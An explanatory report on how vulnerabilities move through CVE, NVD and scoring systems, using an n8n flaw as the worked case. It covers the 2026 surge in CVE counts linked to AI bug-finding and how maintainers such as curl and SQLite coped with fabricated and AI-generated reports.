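# Vulnerability triage when AI multiplies bug reports

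## How a bug report becomes a decision to patch

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or running commands on the machine. Vendors and researchers publish notices of such mistakes every day. For each one, an organisation has to check whether it uses the program and, if so, test and install the corrected version. Few organisations can do that for every notice, so defenders practise vulnerability triage, deciding which flaws to fix today, which can wait for the next maintenance window and which to leave alone.

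Defenders rely on a handful of shared public systems for this sorting, several of which the US government pays for. These systems name each flaw, describe it, score it and record whether attackers use it. In 2026 AI tools sharply raised the number of reported flaws, and in April NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the best-known vulnerability database, stopped trying to analyse every one. Whether the shared systems can still direct defenders to the flaws that matter depends on how they work, which is easiest to see by following one flaw through them.

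### From the finder to a public record

The flaw was in n8n, a program that companies use to connect their other software and automate tasks. A researcher who writes as fatihhcelik found a way for an ordinary logged-in user to make the n8n server run any command. The finder of such a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor or, for a community project, to the maintainers who look after the code. Someone there has to read the report, reproduce the fault and write a correction, which takes skilled people's time. In *n8n RCE(s)*, fatihhcelik thanks n8n's team for handling the process perfectly.

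Next the flaw needs a shared name, which comes from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the list dates from 1999, the non-profit MITRE maintains it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. Each entry is also called a CVE, and the n8n flaw is CVE-2025-68613.

Most CVE numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign identifiers and publish the records within an agreed scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) name software vendors, open-source projects, researchers, national response teams and bug-bounty firms as examples. The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the vendor, has the right of first refusal. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising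 body must judge the case and, if the flaw is real, pass the job to someone else. If the vendor is not a CNA, MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort. It accepts a request directly from the finder if the vendor refuses to make one or cannot be reached.

For n8n, the CNA was GitHub, which hosts the program's source code. According to the official record, the CVE Program's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), GitHub reserved the number at 14:58 UTC on 19 December 2025 and published the record at 22:23 that evening. The record contains a description, the affected versions, links to n8n's advisory and three code changes, a severity rating, and a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of programming mistake.

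GitHub supplied more than the CVE Program requires. A record must include at least one affected product, a type or cause (which a CNA may leave for later if it cannot yet tell), a description in English and one public reference, but it doesn't need a severity score or a machine-readable product name. The CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. A CNA that has tried in good faith and still cannot decide whether something counts as a vulnerability should lean towards assigning an identifier. An identifier therefore means that a CNA had some reason to believe the flaw exists, but it is weak evidence that the flaw is important. The rules leave others to decide whether it is worth working on.

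### Enrichment, and the match to installed software

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies every CVE, usually within an hour. It received the n8n record 52 minutes after publication. OpenCVE mirrors these databases, and its page *CVE-2025-68613* (2025) preserves the record as it first appeared, when the NVD's status was "Received" and CISA had added nothing yet.

Enrichment turns such a record into something software can process. According to NIST, an NVD analyst reads the linked material, searches the web for more and labels the references. The analyst then picks a weakness type, adds a severity rating if the record lacks one, and specifies which products and versions the flaw affects. An experienced colleague checks the result before it is published. The analysts use only public information, so a vague vendor advisory limits what they can add.

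The product statement uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard way of writing product names. GCVE (2025), a public database that gathers several organisations' data on each flaw, reproduces NIST's entry for n8n:

`cpe:2.3:a:n8n:n8n:*:*:*:*:*:node.js:*:*`

The "a" stands for application, the vendor and the product are both n8n, the asterisks match any value, and "node.js" is the environment the program runs in. The name is listed with a version range, from 0.211.0 up to but not including 1.120.4, and a separate entry covers version 1.121.0.

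CISA runs a second enrichment effort, *Vulnrichment*, which gives three quick judgements on each new CVE (described below). It then looks harder at the riskier ones, adding a weakness type, a severity score or a CPE name where the CNA left the field empty and the evidence allows. CISA never overwrites the CNA's data, and it calls consistent product naming the hardest part to produce and maintain. The update log on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* (NVD) shows that since 2024 the NVD has also taken in references, severity scores and weakness types from CNAs and CISA. CPE names are not on that list. For the n8n flaw, the CPE name in the public data came only from NIST.

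The next step depends on matching names. A scanner lists the organisation's installed software and compares it with the published entries. A server with n8n 1.119.0 falls inside the affected range and raises an alert, while one with 1.120.4 does not. If the CPE entry is missing or uses an odd name, a scanner that relies on CPE reports nothing, just as it would for a safe machine.

Open-source components can be matched to a vulnerability without a CPE, because developers install them from public package registries under fixed names. OSV's *GHSA-v98v-ff95-f3cp* (2025), an entry in an open database of such flaws, ties the n8n problem to the package "n8n" in npm, the main JavaScript registry. The entry, which GitHub reviewed on 22 December, gives 1.122.0 as the fixed version in its prose, but its machine-readable ranges also list 1.120.4 and 1.121.1 as fixes, so someone reading only the text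 might make a bigger upgrade than necessary. Package names don't help much with firewalls, phones or commercial software, which no public registry lists.

### What the ranking signals measure

Matching leaves most organisations with more alerts than their staff can handle. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of over 600 security professionals in which 67% felt they lacked the time to deal with every vulnerability. So defenders rank vulnerabilities, and they have four main public signals for doing so.

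The oldest scoring system in common use is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or above as Critical. CVSS has three main groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself: how an attacker reaches it, what the attack requires and how much damage it does. Threat metrics (called Temporal metrics in version 3) adjust the score for the state of exploitation. Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score for its own set-up. Public databases normally show only the Base score.

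GitHub rated the n8n flaw by choosing a value for each of the eight Base metrics in CVSS version 3.1, then recorded the choices in a string of abbreviations called a vector. It judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network (AV:N), without special conditions (AC:L), using an ordinary account (PR:L) and without any action by a victim (UI:N). It also judged that the damage would extend beyond the vulnerable component (S:C, "scope changed") and that the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability would be severe. NIST's analysts chose the same values except for scope, which they rated unchanged (S:U).

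Each letter has a fixed weight in the CVSS 3.1 formula. Three "high" impacts combine to 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915. Impact is then 6.42 × 0.915 if the scope is unchanged, or 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ if it changes. When the attacker needs an ordinary account, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, with 0.68 replacing 0.62 if the scope changes.

| | GitHub (scope changed) | NIST (scope unchanged) |
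|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.05 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 3.11 | 2.84 |
| Combined | (6.05 + 3.11) × 1.08 = 9.89 | 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71 |
| Score, rounded up | 9.9, Critical | 8.8, High |

One judgement call about scope moves the flaw across the line between High and Critical, and an organisation that patches only Critical flaws in a hurry would treat it differently depending on whose number its tool displays. (The official CVE record adds a third number. Its score field prints 10, although its own vector works out at 9.9.)

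The Environmental metrics can lower a score less than one might hope. If a company lets only machines on the same local network reach n8n, it can change "network" to "adjacent" in the vector, which lowers NIST's score from 8.8 to 8.0. That is still High, even though the company has shut out nearly everyone on the internet.

Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* defines the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score as the probability of "exploitation activity being observed" within the next 30 days. The score is recalculated daily and covers only attacks that somebody's sensors detect. According to Koscinski and colleagues, the model draws on the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and the availability of attack code. It leaves out how much harm an attack would do and what protections a given organisation has. The n8n flaw's score was 0.63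 on 5 June 2026, higher than about 98% of scored CVEs. Attacks on it had begun months earlier, so that score cannot show whether EPSS gave any warning. Only backtests across many flaws can measure the accuracy of EPSS.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (CISA KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already used, rather than forecasting which ones they will use. Each listing comes with a deadline for US federal agencies. CISA added the n8n flaw on 11 March 2026 and set a due date of 25 March. A flaw can be listed only after people or machines notice an attack. Several sources noticed attacks on n8n, including honeypots, decoy servers that the internet company Akamai runs around the world to attract attackers. Lefton (2026), in *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*, reported that these honeypots had caught attempts to exploit the flaw in mid-January. The company VulnCheck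 keeps a larger catalog of exploited flaws, VulnCheck KEV, so counts from the two catalogs differ.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) dispenses with numbers and ends in an instruction. CISA's version is a decision tree with four questions:

- Is there exploitation: none, a public demonstration of an attack, or active attacks?
- Can an attacker automate the steps from scouting a target to breaking in?
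- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the software?
- How much do the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system?

The decision tree leads to one of four labels. Track means patching on the normal schedule, and Track\* means doing the same while monitoring the vulnerability more closely. Attend means patching sooner than normal and involving supervisors. Act means patching as soon as possible and informing the organisation's leadership.

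Vulnrichment publishes answers to the first three questions. For n8n, CISA judged that exploitation was active, that it was not automatable, and that the impact was total. Nobody outside the organisation can answer the fourth, so a hospital that routes patient messages through n8n and a hobbyist who runs it at home can reach different labels from the same public record.

Severity, likelihood and local exposure measure different things, and much confusion in triage comes from treating them as competing measures of the same thing. Severity is how bad a successful attack would be and how little it requires. Likelihood is the chance that someone will attack the flaw somewhere. Local exposure is whether an attacker can reach a particular copy of the program and what they could get to from there. A flaw with a severity score of 9.9 is no problem for an organisation that does not run the affected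 program, while a flaw with a middling score may be an emergency if it is on a public-facing server under active attack.

Koscinski and colleagues applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months and found very little agreement between them. Some of that disagreement is expected because the systems were built to measure different things, and it would remain even if every score were perfect. A team's choice of scoring system therefore largely determines the order of its queue.

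Public data are least informative about a company's own exposure. Intel 471's *Zerobot botnet exploits critical vulnerability impacting n8n AI orchestration platform* counted 71,537 n8n servers open to the internet on 16 March 2026, whether patched or not. A company can't learn from such a count whether any of the servers are its own.

### The fix, and the fix to the fix

In the last step, the people who run the software install a corrected version or, if that has to wait, reduce the risk. n8n's advisory suggests letting only fully trusted users create workflows and running the program with restricted system privileges and network access, but warns that these are short-term measures.

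After the December release, fatihhcelik found a way around the fix, then a way around the next one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026), an advisory dated 4 February, records the further patches under a new CVE number. Defenders who had patched promptly in December had to match, rank and patch again. According to fatihhcelik, the two CVEs could count as one vulnerability. Under the CNA rules, a CNA may assign a new identifier to what an incomplete fix leaves open or keep the old one. CVE counts therefore depend on these decisions as well as on the number of flaws.

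### Four measures of a prioritization rule

A prioritization rule is a policy for picking which CVEs to act on, such as "everything rated Critical" or "everything with an EPSS above 0.1". To compare rules, take all N CVEs from some period. Attackers exploit E of them. The rule selects S, H of which are exploited. The last column uses invented figures for a year with 10,000 CVEs, of which attackers exploit 250. The rule selects 500 CVEs and catches 100 of the 250.

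| Measure | What it is | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | share of all CVEs that the rule selects | S ÷ N | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% |
| Coverage | share of exploited CVEs that the rule selects | H ÷ E | 100 ÷ 250 = 40% |
| Efficiency | share of selected CVEs that attackers exploit | H ÷ S | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| Base rate | share of all CVEs that attackers exploit | E ÷ N | 250 ÷ 10,000 = 2.5% |

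The rule misses 150 exploited flaws, and 400 of its 500 patches go to flaws that no one is known to have attacked. It still does eight times better than chance, since 500 CVEs picked at random would include only about 12 or 13 exploited ones. Selecting every CVE would raise coverage to 100% but lower efficiency to the base rate of 2.5%.

The four measures are tied together:

efficiency = coverage × base rate ÷ effort

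In the example, coverage of 0.40 times a base rate of 0.025, divided by effort of 0.05, gives an efficiency of 0.20. If the number of published CVEs grows much faster than the number that attackers use, the base rate falls, and a rule with the same coverage and effort becomes less efficient.

These measures depend on E, which nobody knows exactly. In practice, E is the number of CVEs for which someone has noticed and reported an attack, so a flaw exploited without anyone noticing is counted as unexploited. Patching a flaw that hasn't been attacked isn't always a waste either, because attackers may exploit it later. The measures are better for comparing rules on the same data than for judging a rule in absolute terms.

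### Four tests

Whether the public systems survive a flood of AI-found flaws comes down to four tests, in the order in which a flaw meets them.

1. Flaws get recorded. Somebody reads the report, a CNA assigns a number and the record appears. The n8n flaw took under eight hours from reserved number to public record, but that clock leaves out the time the report spent with the maintainers, which is where a flood of reports would be felt first.

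2. Records get usable data. At the least a scanner needs a product name and a version range that it can match, and a ranking needs something to rank by. For n8n, GitHub, NIST and CISA each supplied part of this.

3. A ranking within capacity catches what attackers use. This means high coverage at an effort that defenders can afford, and no single case can settle it.

4. The signal comes in time, which means before the attacks and with enough days left to install the fix. The n8n flaw had a severity score from the first evening. Attack code was public on GitHub three days later, according to avleonov, in *About Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, who also points to a report from 26 December of signs of real attacks. Lefton describes the January attempts as the first reported, so the sources differ by about three weeks on when exploitation began. The CISA KEV listing came 82 days after publication.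 Defenders who patched on severity alone had a few days' head start, and those who waited for the listing were at least eight weeks late.

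## How many more vulnerabilities are being published

The n8n flaw was one of 47,801 CVEs published in 2025. Another 106,057 were published in the first eleven months of 2026, two and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025. Both totals are sums of the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that mostly tracks progress in AI, sorts every record in the CVE Program's repository by the date it became public.

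Other counts differ a little, except for 2020, where they differ a lot. The technology news site The Stack (2021) counted 19,249 CVEs for 2020, about 5,000 more than Epoch AI. For 2025, The Stack published a count of 48,185 by Jerry Gamblin, a Cisco researcher who also co-writes the best-known CVE forecast. *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), by the security software company DefectDojo, uses totals taken from the NVD on 25 October.

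| Year | CVE List, from Epoch AI | Change | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | | 19,249 (The Stack) |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% | |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% | |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% | |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% | 40,704 in the NVD (DefectDojo) |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% | 48,185 (The Stack) |
| 2026, to 30 November | 106,057 | +150% on the same months of 2025 | 88,770 in the NVD by 25 October (DefectDojo) |

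The sources' counts for 2024 and 2025 are within 3% of each other. The rise in 2021 is doubtful, because The Stack had counted 19,733 CVEs by 7 December of that year, only slightly more than its figure for 2020.

### From 45,000 in July to 100,000 in November

The NVD had recorded 45,207 new CVEs for the year by 27 July, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). By 18 November, sixteen weeks later, the year's total had passed 100,000, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). A change in counting method is unlikely to explain such a steep rise, because Epoch AI's totals rose every month, from 5,649 in April to 9,756 in July, 14,922 in September and 17,223 in November.

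The date also fits. The CVE List had 88,834 records for the year by the end of October, and at November's average of 574 a day it would have passed 100,000 around 20 November. The NVD's total is slightly higher, perhaps because it includes records that the CVE Program later withdrew, and should have reached 100,000 around 14 November. So the 100,000 are ordinary CVE records that became public in 2026, though some of the flaws are older. The figure doesn't show who or what found them.

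Google's analysts counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Their monthly count more than doubled, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled.

The growth may be slowing. Epoch AI's monthly total rose by 22% in September, 14% in October and 1% in November. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). DefectDojo expects most of the increase to last, because each new model makes the search cheaper. One flat month can't settle this, particularly since the total fell by 29% from October to November in 2025 and then jumped in December.

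### What FIRST's forecast assumed

The most quoted forecast comes from FIRST, an association of incident response teams that also publishes the CVSS standard. In February, it forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST (2026) explained that it had designed the model to reflect the range of possible outcomes, which made any single number somewhat less accurate. In June, it raised the forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). The NVD's total passed that figure in mid-September.

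Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, set out the workings behind the new figure. The model uses exponential smoothing on daily CVE counts from January 2020 to the end of April 2026. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

new level = α × today's count + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.1, the old level is 180 and 400 CVEs are published that day, the new level is 202. Versions used for forecasting can keep similar running estimates of the trend and the weekly cycle, then extend them forward. The method has no information about causes, so if the data end in April, it can only continue the conditions of April and the years before.

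| 2026 | Gamblin's forecast | Published, from Epoch AI | Published ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 1.3 |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 1.4 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1.7 |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 2.2 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 2.6 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 2.9 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 3.1 |

Gamblin warned that the model assumes the current pattern of publication will persist. He said volumes might be lower than it predicts if GitHub finished numbering its older advisories or VulnCheck's output levelled off.

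One widely repeated number about the earlier miss is misleading. Gamblin calculated that CVEs from January to April were 46% above the February forecast, and Salivio's news report gives that percentage alongside FIRST's published median of 59,427. But Gamblin used a different full-year figure, 43,757. Spread evenly over the year, the published median implies about 19,800 CVEs by the end of April, and the actual count of 20,293 was only 2% higher. The February forecast was still on track in spring and went wrong in summer.

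The count may exceed even the forecast's wide interval before the end of December. The CVE List reached 109,348 on 5 December, and at November's pace it will pass the interval's upper limit of 117,673 around the 20th.

### The case that AI is the cause

A CVE record does not have to include how the flaw was found. People who attribute the growth to AI therefore rely on the timing of the increase, vendors' statements about their own work, and the minority of flaws credited to an AI tool.

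The best-known timing argument is Epoch AI's. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted the High and Critical CVEs of 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Mozilla and the Linux kernel project. To keep out noisy submissions from less reputable sources, Epoch AI chose makers of widely used products and major open-source projects with at least 50 CVEs since 2020. Emberson compared June 2026 with the highest month before the announcement, a harder test than comparing it with an average month, and found that June was about 3.5 times higher.

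A later update, Epoch AI (2026), extended the series. It also lowered the multiple, because organisations had amended and rescored old entries, raising the previous monthly high from roughly 440 to 490. June's total of about 1,550 was just over three times that high, and July's 2,500 was about five times.

In Epoch AI's monthly table, High and Critical CVEs from all CNAs rose from 2,926 in March to 4,125 in June. Without the 21 organisations, the count rose from roughly 2,400 to roughly 2,600. Most of the increase therefore came from these large vendors and projects, many of which had early access to the new models. This fits well with the explanation that AI is finding more vulnerabilities.

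Greater interest in finding bugs may also explain part of the spike, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The 21 organisations include both Glasswing partners and others. Comparing the two groups would be more informative, and anyone could make that comparison because the public records name the CNA. The timing doesn't point to a single model either, since OpenAI opened a similar partner programme on 7 May. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said it was unclear whether Mythos was ahead of the existing trend in discovering flaws.

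In mid-May, VulnCheck, a company that catalogs exploited flaws, compared each supplier's CVEs since 1 January with those from the same period of 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *The First CVE Wave*). CVEs rose 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 157% for Mozilla and 476% for GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers for many open-source projects. The period includes more than three months before the Mythos announcement, so these figures cannot measure its effect. The Chrome and Mozilla percentages also rest on small numbers. By Gamblin's count, Chrome went from 52 CVEs to 252 between January and April, and Mozilla from 73 to 176. Together they added about 300, while the whole list grew by about 4,300.

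The figures from July onward are much larger. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 security patches, against 309 in July 2025, according to The Next Web. The number of distinct CVEs is smaller, because a flaw in a shared component can need patches in several products. Microsoft fixed 622 vulnerabilities in July, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Before June it had averaged about 100 a month, by Talos's count.

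Vendors give different accounts of these numbers. Microsoft credited AI discovery for its July record. Mozilla said its Firefox team had used frontier AI models to look for old flaws since February. Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub said that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of its volume and no project for more than about 7%, which rules out a single prolific reporter as the cause but doesn't show that AI was. Garrity suspected AI in Chrome's case but found no confirmation of which tools Google had used. Vendors' statements deserve weight because they know their own methods better than any outsider, but Microsoft launched its own AI discovery tool in May and has a commercial reason to advertise such results.

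The strongest evidence that AI helped find a particular flaw is a credit that names it. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a serious flaw in the messaging program ActiveMQ with Anthropic's Claude, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human." But few CVEs include such an account. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities with AI credits across two datasets. If all of them became public in the first half of 2026, they made up 3% of that half-year's 34,903 CVEs and about 9% of the increase over the first half of 2025.

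That 3% is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because crediting is voluntary and a company that finds a bug in its own code has little reason to name the tool. Google itself found most of the flaws fixed in one recent Chrome update. But a credit doesn't show that the finder would have missed the flaw without AI. AI is the most likely main cause of the growth since May among the large vendors, but nobody has the data to calculate its share.

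### Other explanations

A different explanation fits the first four months of the year better. GitHub published 3,528 more CVEs than in the same months of 2025, about four-fifths of the list's net growth. Gamblin attributes this to a larger curation team and a campaign to give CVE numbers to advisories that GitHub had published without them. VulnCheck, which assigns CVE numbers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, added another 811. On this reading, the growth came from a backlog of known flaws, and Gamblin put AI-found CVEs at under 1% of the total.

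Ficorilli describes GitHub's rise as a change in how people report vulnerabilities across open source, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it comes from backfilling old advisories. Comparing CVE dates with advisory dates would show who is right, since a 2026 CVE attached to a 2023 advisory is backfill. Either way, backfill is too small to explain the growth during the rest of the year. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck together to publish about 10,800 CVEs from May to December, or 1,350 a month, but by November the whole list was growing by 11,600 more CVEs a month than in April.

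The number of published records also grew partly because more organisations can file them as CNAs, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics. Some of these records would previously have come from MITRE, whose own output fell by 29% in early 2026 as more than 400 other CNAs numbered flaws in their own products. New CNAs could not have caused the surge at Microsoft or Oracle.

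A single organisation's assignment policy can change the total number of CVEs. The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes backported to older versions, which helps explain that year's 40% rise. In early 2026, however, Linux's count was up by only 27%, or 218 CVEs.

YesWeHack's *CVE surge*, from a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, lists WordPress among the factors behind earlier growth, along with European laws that require organisations to handle vulnerability reports. Patchstack, a CNA that specialises in WordPress plugins, supplied a fifth of all CVEs between January and April 2025, but a year later its output had dropped by 43%.

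There is also more software to search, and programmers write it faster with AI. DefectDojo cites a survey of 831 engineers in which 97% already used AI coding assistants. This growth in code may matter over several years, but the amount of code in the world did not triple between April and November, and Mozilla's AI campaign targeted old flaws.

The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that vendors now assign CVEs to bugs they once fixed silently. A vendor that is its own CNA has wide discretion over what it announces from its internal testing. If Oracle, for example, had started announcing fixes it used to fold into routine releases, its count would rise even if it found no more bugs than before. Outsiders can check for this in open-source projects by comparing code changes with CVEs, but only the vendor can check closed products. No vendor has reported such a change for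 2026, but that is only weak evidence against one, since vendors don't have to report it.

### What the totals leave out

The number of published CVEs is a poor measure of how many organisations are exposed, because a CVE in a plugin with forty users counts the same as one in Windows.

The number of published vulnerabilities also doesn't show how serious the new ones are, and published breakdowns by severity conflict. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, reported that the share of critical vulnerabilities had roughly halved as the total grew. In Epoch AI's table, the share rated Critical rose from 8% in 2025 to 11% in the first eleven months of 2026. Epoch AI uses the CNA's own score when there is one and a third party's when there isn't, so the conflict may be partly due to the two using scores from different sources.

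A CVE isn't always one flaw. Jericho (2026), writing from the perspective of VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, compared the 48,175 CVEs of 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities VulnDB tracked that year. He concluded that at least 4,000 CVEs did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. He adds that neither MITRE nor the NVD tracks disclosure dates, so their data cannot show how much disclosures grow each year. CVE counts can also be too low. Anthropic's model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox version, but Mozilla published only 176 CVEs in the first four months of the year, so many of those bugs did not get their own CVE.

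Many known flaws never get a CVE number. VulnDB holds over 116,000 vulnerabilities without one. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of FIRST's June update, says that nobody will register flaws in programs an AI writes on demand for a single use. Other findings are still waiting for vendors to confirm or fix them. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings by its models. The Next Web reports that 126 of the 1,611 entries in Anthropic's public disclosure ledger had become published CVEs by late July.

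## What the people who receive the reports describe

A flaw gets a CVE number only after somebody has read a report and believed it. The evidence about that step comes from maintainers, vendors and security firms that publish accounts of particular batches of reports. One well-documented account is enough to prove that a process can fail in a certain way, but not to show how often it does, because people rarely write about years when little goes wrong.

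### Flaws that did not exist

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability advisories. Many concerned SQLite, a small database engine built into phones, browsers and much other software, and the rest covered an image library and an audio library for hobbyist circuit boards. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, an analysis for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the 55 were made up and that the other described a real bug but gave unreliable details.

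Berger took six of the SQLite advisories, built the versions they named from the official source code, and ran each advisory's demonstration attack under a tool that reports memory errors. Nothing crashed, and in three cases SQLite rejected the input before reaching the allegedly vulnerable code. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines in that version. Another placed the bug in a function that SQLite's developers added later. A third listed the bug as fixed in a release that had not changed the relevant file.

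Berger also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged them. Such detectors make mistakes, but the reported flaws don't exist, whoever wrote the advisories. Berger gives only the totals for the other 49, but others reached similar results. Hipp (2026), SQLite's author, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample had turned up nothing valid. The Linux distributor SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the CVEs through Anthropic's Claude, which classified them as fabricated.

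The fake reports were submitted through MITRE's public request form. SQLite has no CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) of its own, so MITRE assigned the CVE numbers. According to Hipp, it did so without contacting SQLite's developers. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign numbers for other people's code work on an honour system, and often lack the money or software to reproduce the reported bugs.

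During enrichment, the six records that Berger tested received NVD scores from 7.5 to 9.8. Three were rated Critical, and CISA's enrichment team agreed with those ratings. Three of the six also carried the CPE name for SQLite 3.41.0, so a scanner could have flagged real machines running that version. Berger blames the NVD's retreat from full analysis since 2024. But a full analysis might have missed the fakes too, because NVD analysts work from public documents and the steps NIST describes don't include reproducing the bug.

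Other databases then copied the records. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first rated one of the fakes 10.0, then lowered the rating to 7.6. German and Dutch government cybersecurity agencies had to withdraw their own advisories, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*.

Nair (2026) opened an entry for one of the fakes in Red Hat's bug tracker on the morning of 28 July, and a packager closed it as "completely bogus" less than five hours later. The packager is the first person on record as checking a fake against the software. Red Hat's page for a different fake still showed a score of 10.0 a day later, so the packager's verdict had not reached the people who set the scores. MITRE rejected the batch on 31 July.

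The easiest check that would have stopped these records is opening the cited file at the cited line, which a script could do for any open-source program. A more careful forger could get past it by citing real functions. Running the demonstration attack is a much stronger test, and so is asking the developers, though that gives them more work. MITRE plans to expand its verification of requesters' internet domains, which would help establish who sent a request but not whether the bug exists. Berger, quoted in The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*, points out that checking a convincing fake takes as much work as ever, even though making one now takes almost none.

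SQLite was a poor target for a forged vulnerability record because its code is public and its author answers questions. A forged record for a closed or abandoned product might go unnoticed for much longer, and nobody knows how many such records exist.

### From junk to too many good reports

Most bad reports don't reach the CVE list because a maintainer reads them and throws them out. The curl project, a small team whose program transfers data for a huge range of other software, has documented the burden of this work. It used to run a bug bounty, paying for reports of real vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports that sounded plausible but were wrong, known as AI slop. In January 2026 seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

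LWN, a Linux news site, describes several remedies that Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had already tried. A form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February curl ended its bug bounty.

The junk reports to curl stopped, but in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. About 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, a share as high as before the AI era or slightly higher. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

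It is unclear from Stenberg's account whether the reports improved more because the payments ended or because AI models got better. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, since other projects saw the same change at about the same time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer also quoted by Willison, said that reports across open source suddenly went from obviously wrong to real. But payments still seem to attract bad reports. In Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, the bounty company Bugcrowd said that its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March and that most were false or poor. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. HackerOne, another bounty company, stopped taking submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

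Good reports were harder on curl's maintainers than bad ones, because they couldn't dismiss the good ones. The team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. The CVE Program had warned that curl, as a CNA, had to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. Stenberg considered the break a success, although he could not yet rule out that attackers had gained from it.

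On 26 October curl changed its procedure again. People now report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and only the serious ones stay private. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, Stenberg accepts that attackers will see the minor flaws somewhat earlier. He also considered dismissing low-severity reports, but this would be pointless because the CVE Program's appeals process lets someone else assign a CVE number to a real flaw if curl declines to.

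The Linux kernel's security list followed a similar course. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau, in a comment that Willison reposted, said it received two or three reports a week two years ago, about ten a week in 2025 and five to ten a day by early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also saw duplicates every day for the first time, as different people found the same bug with similar tools.

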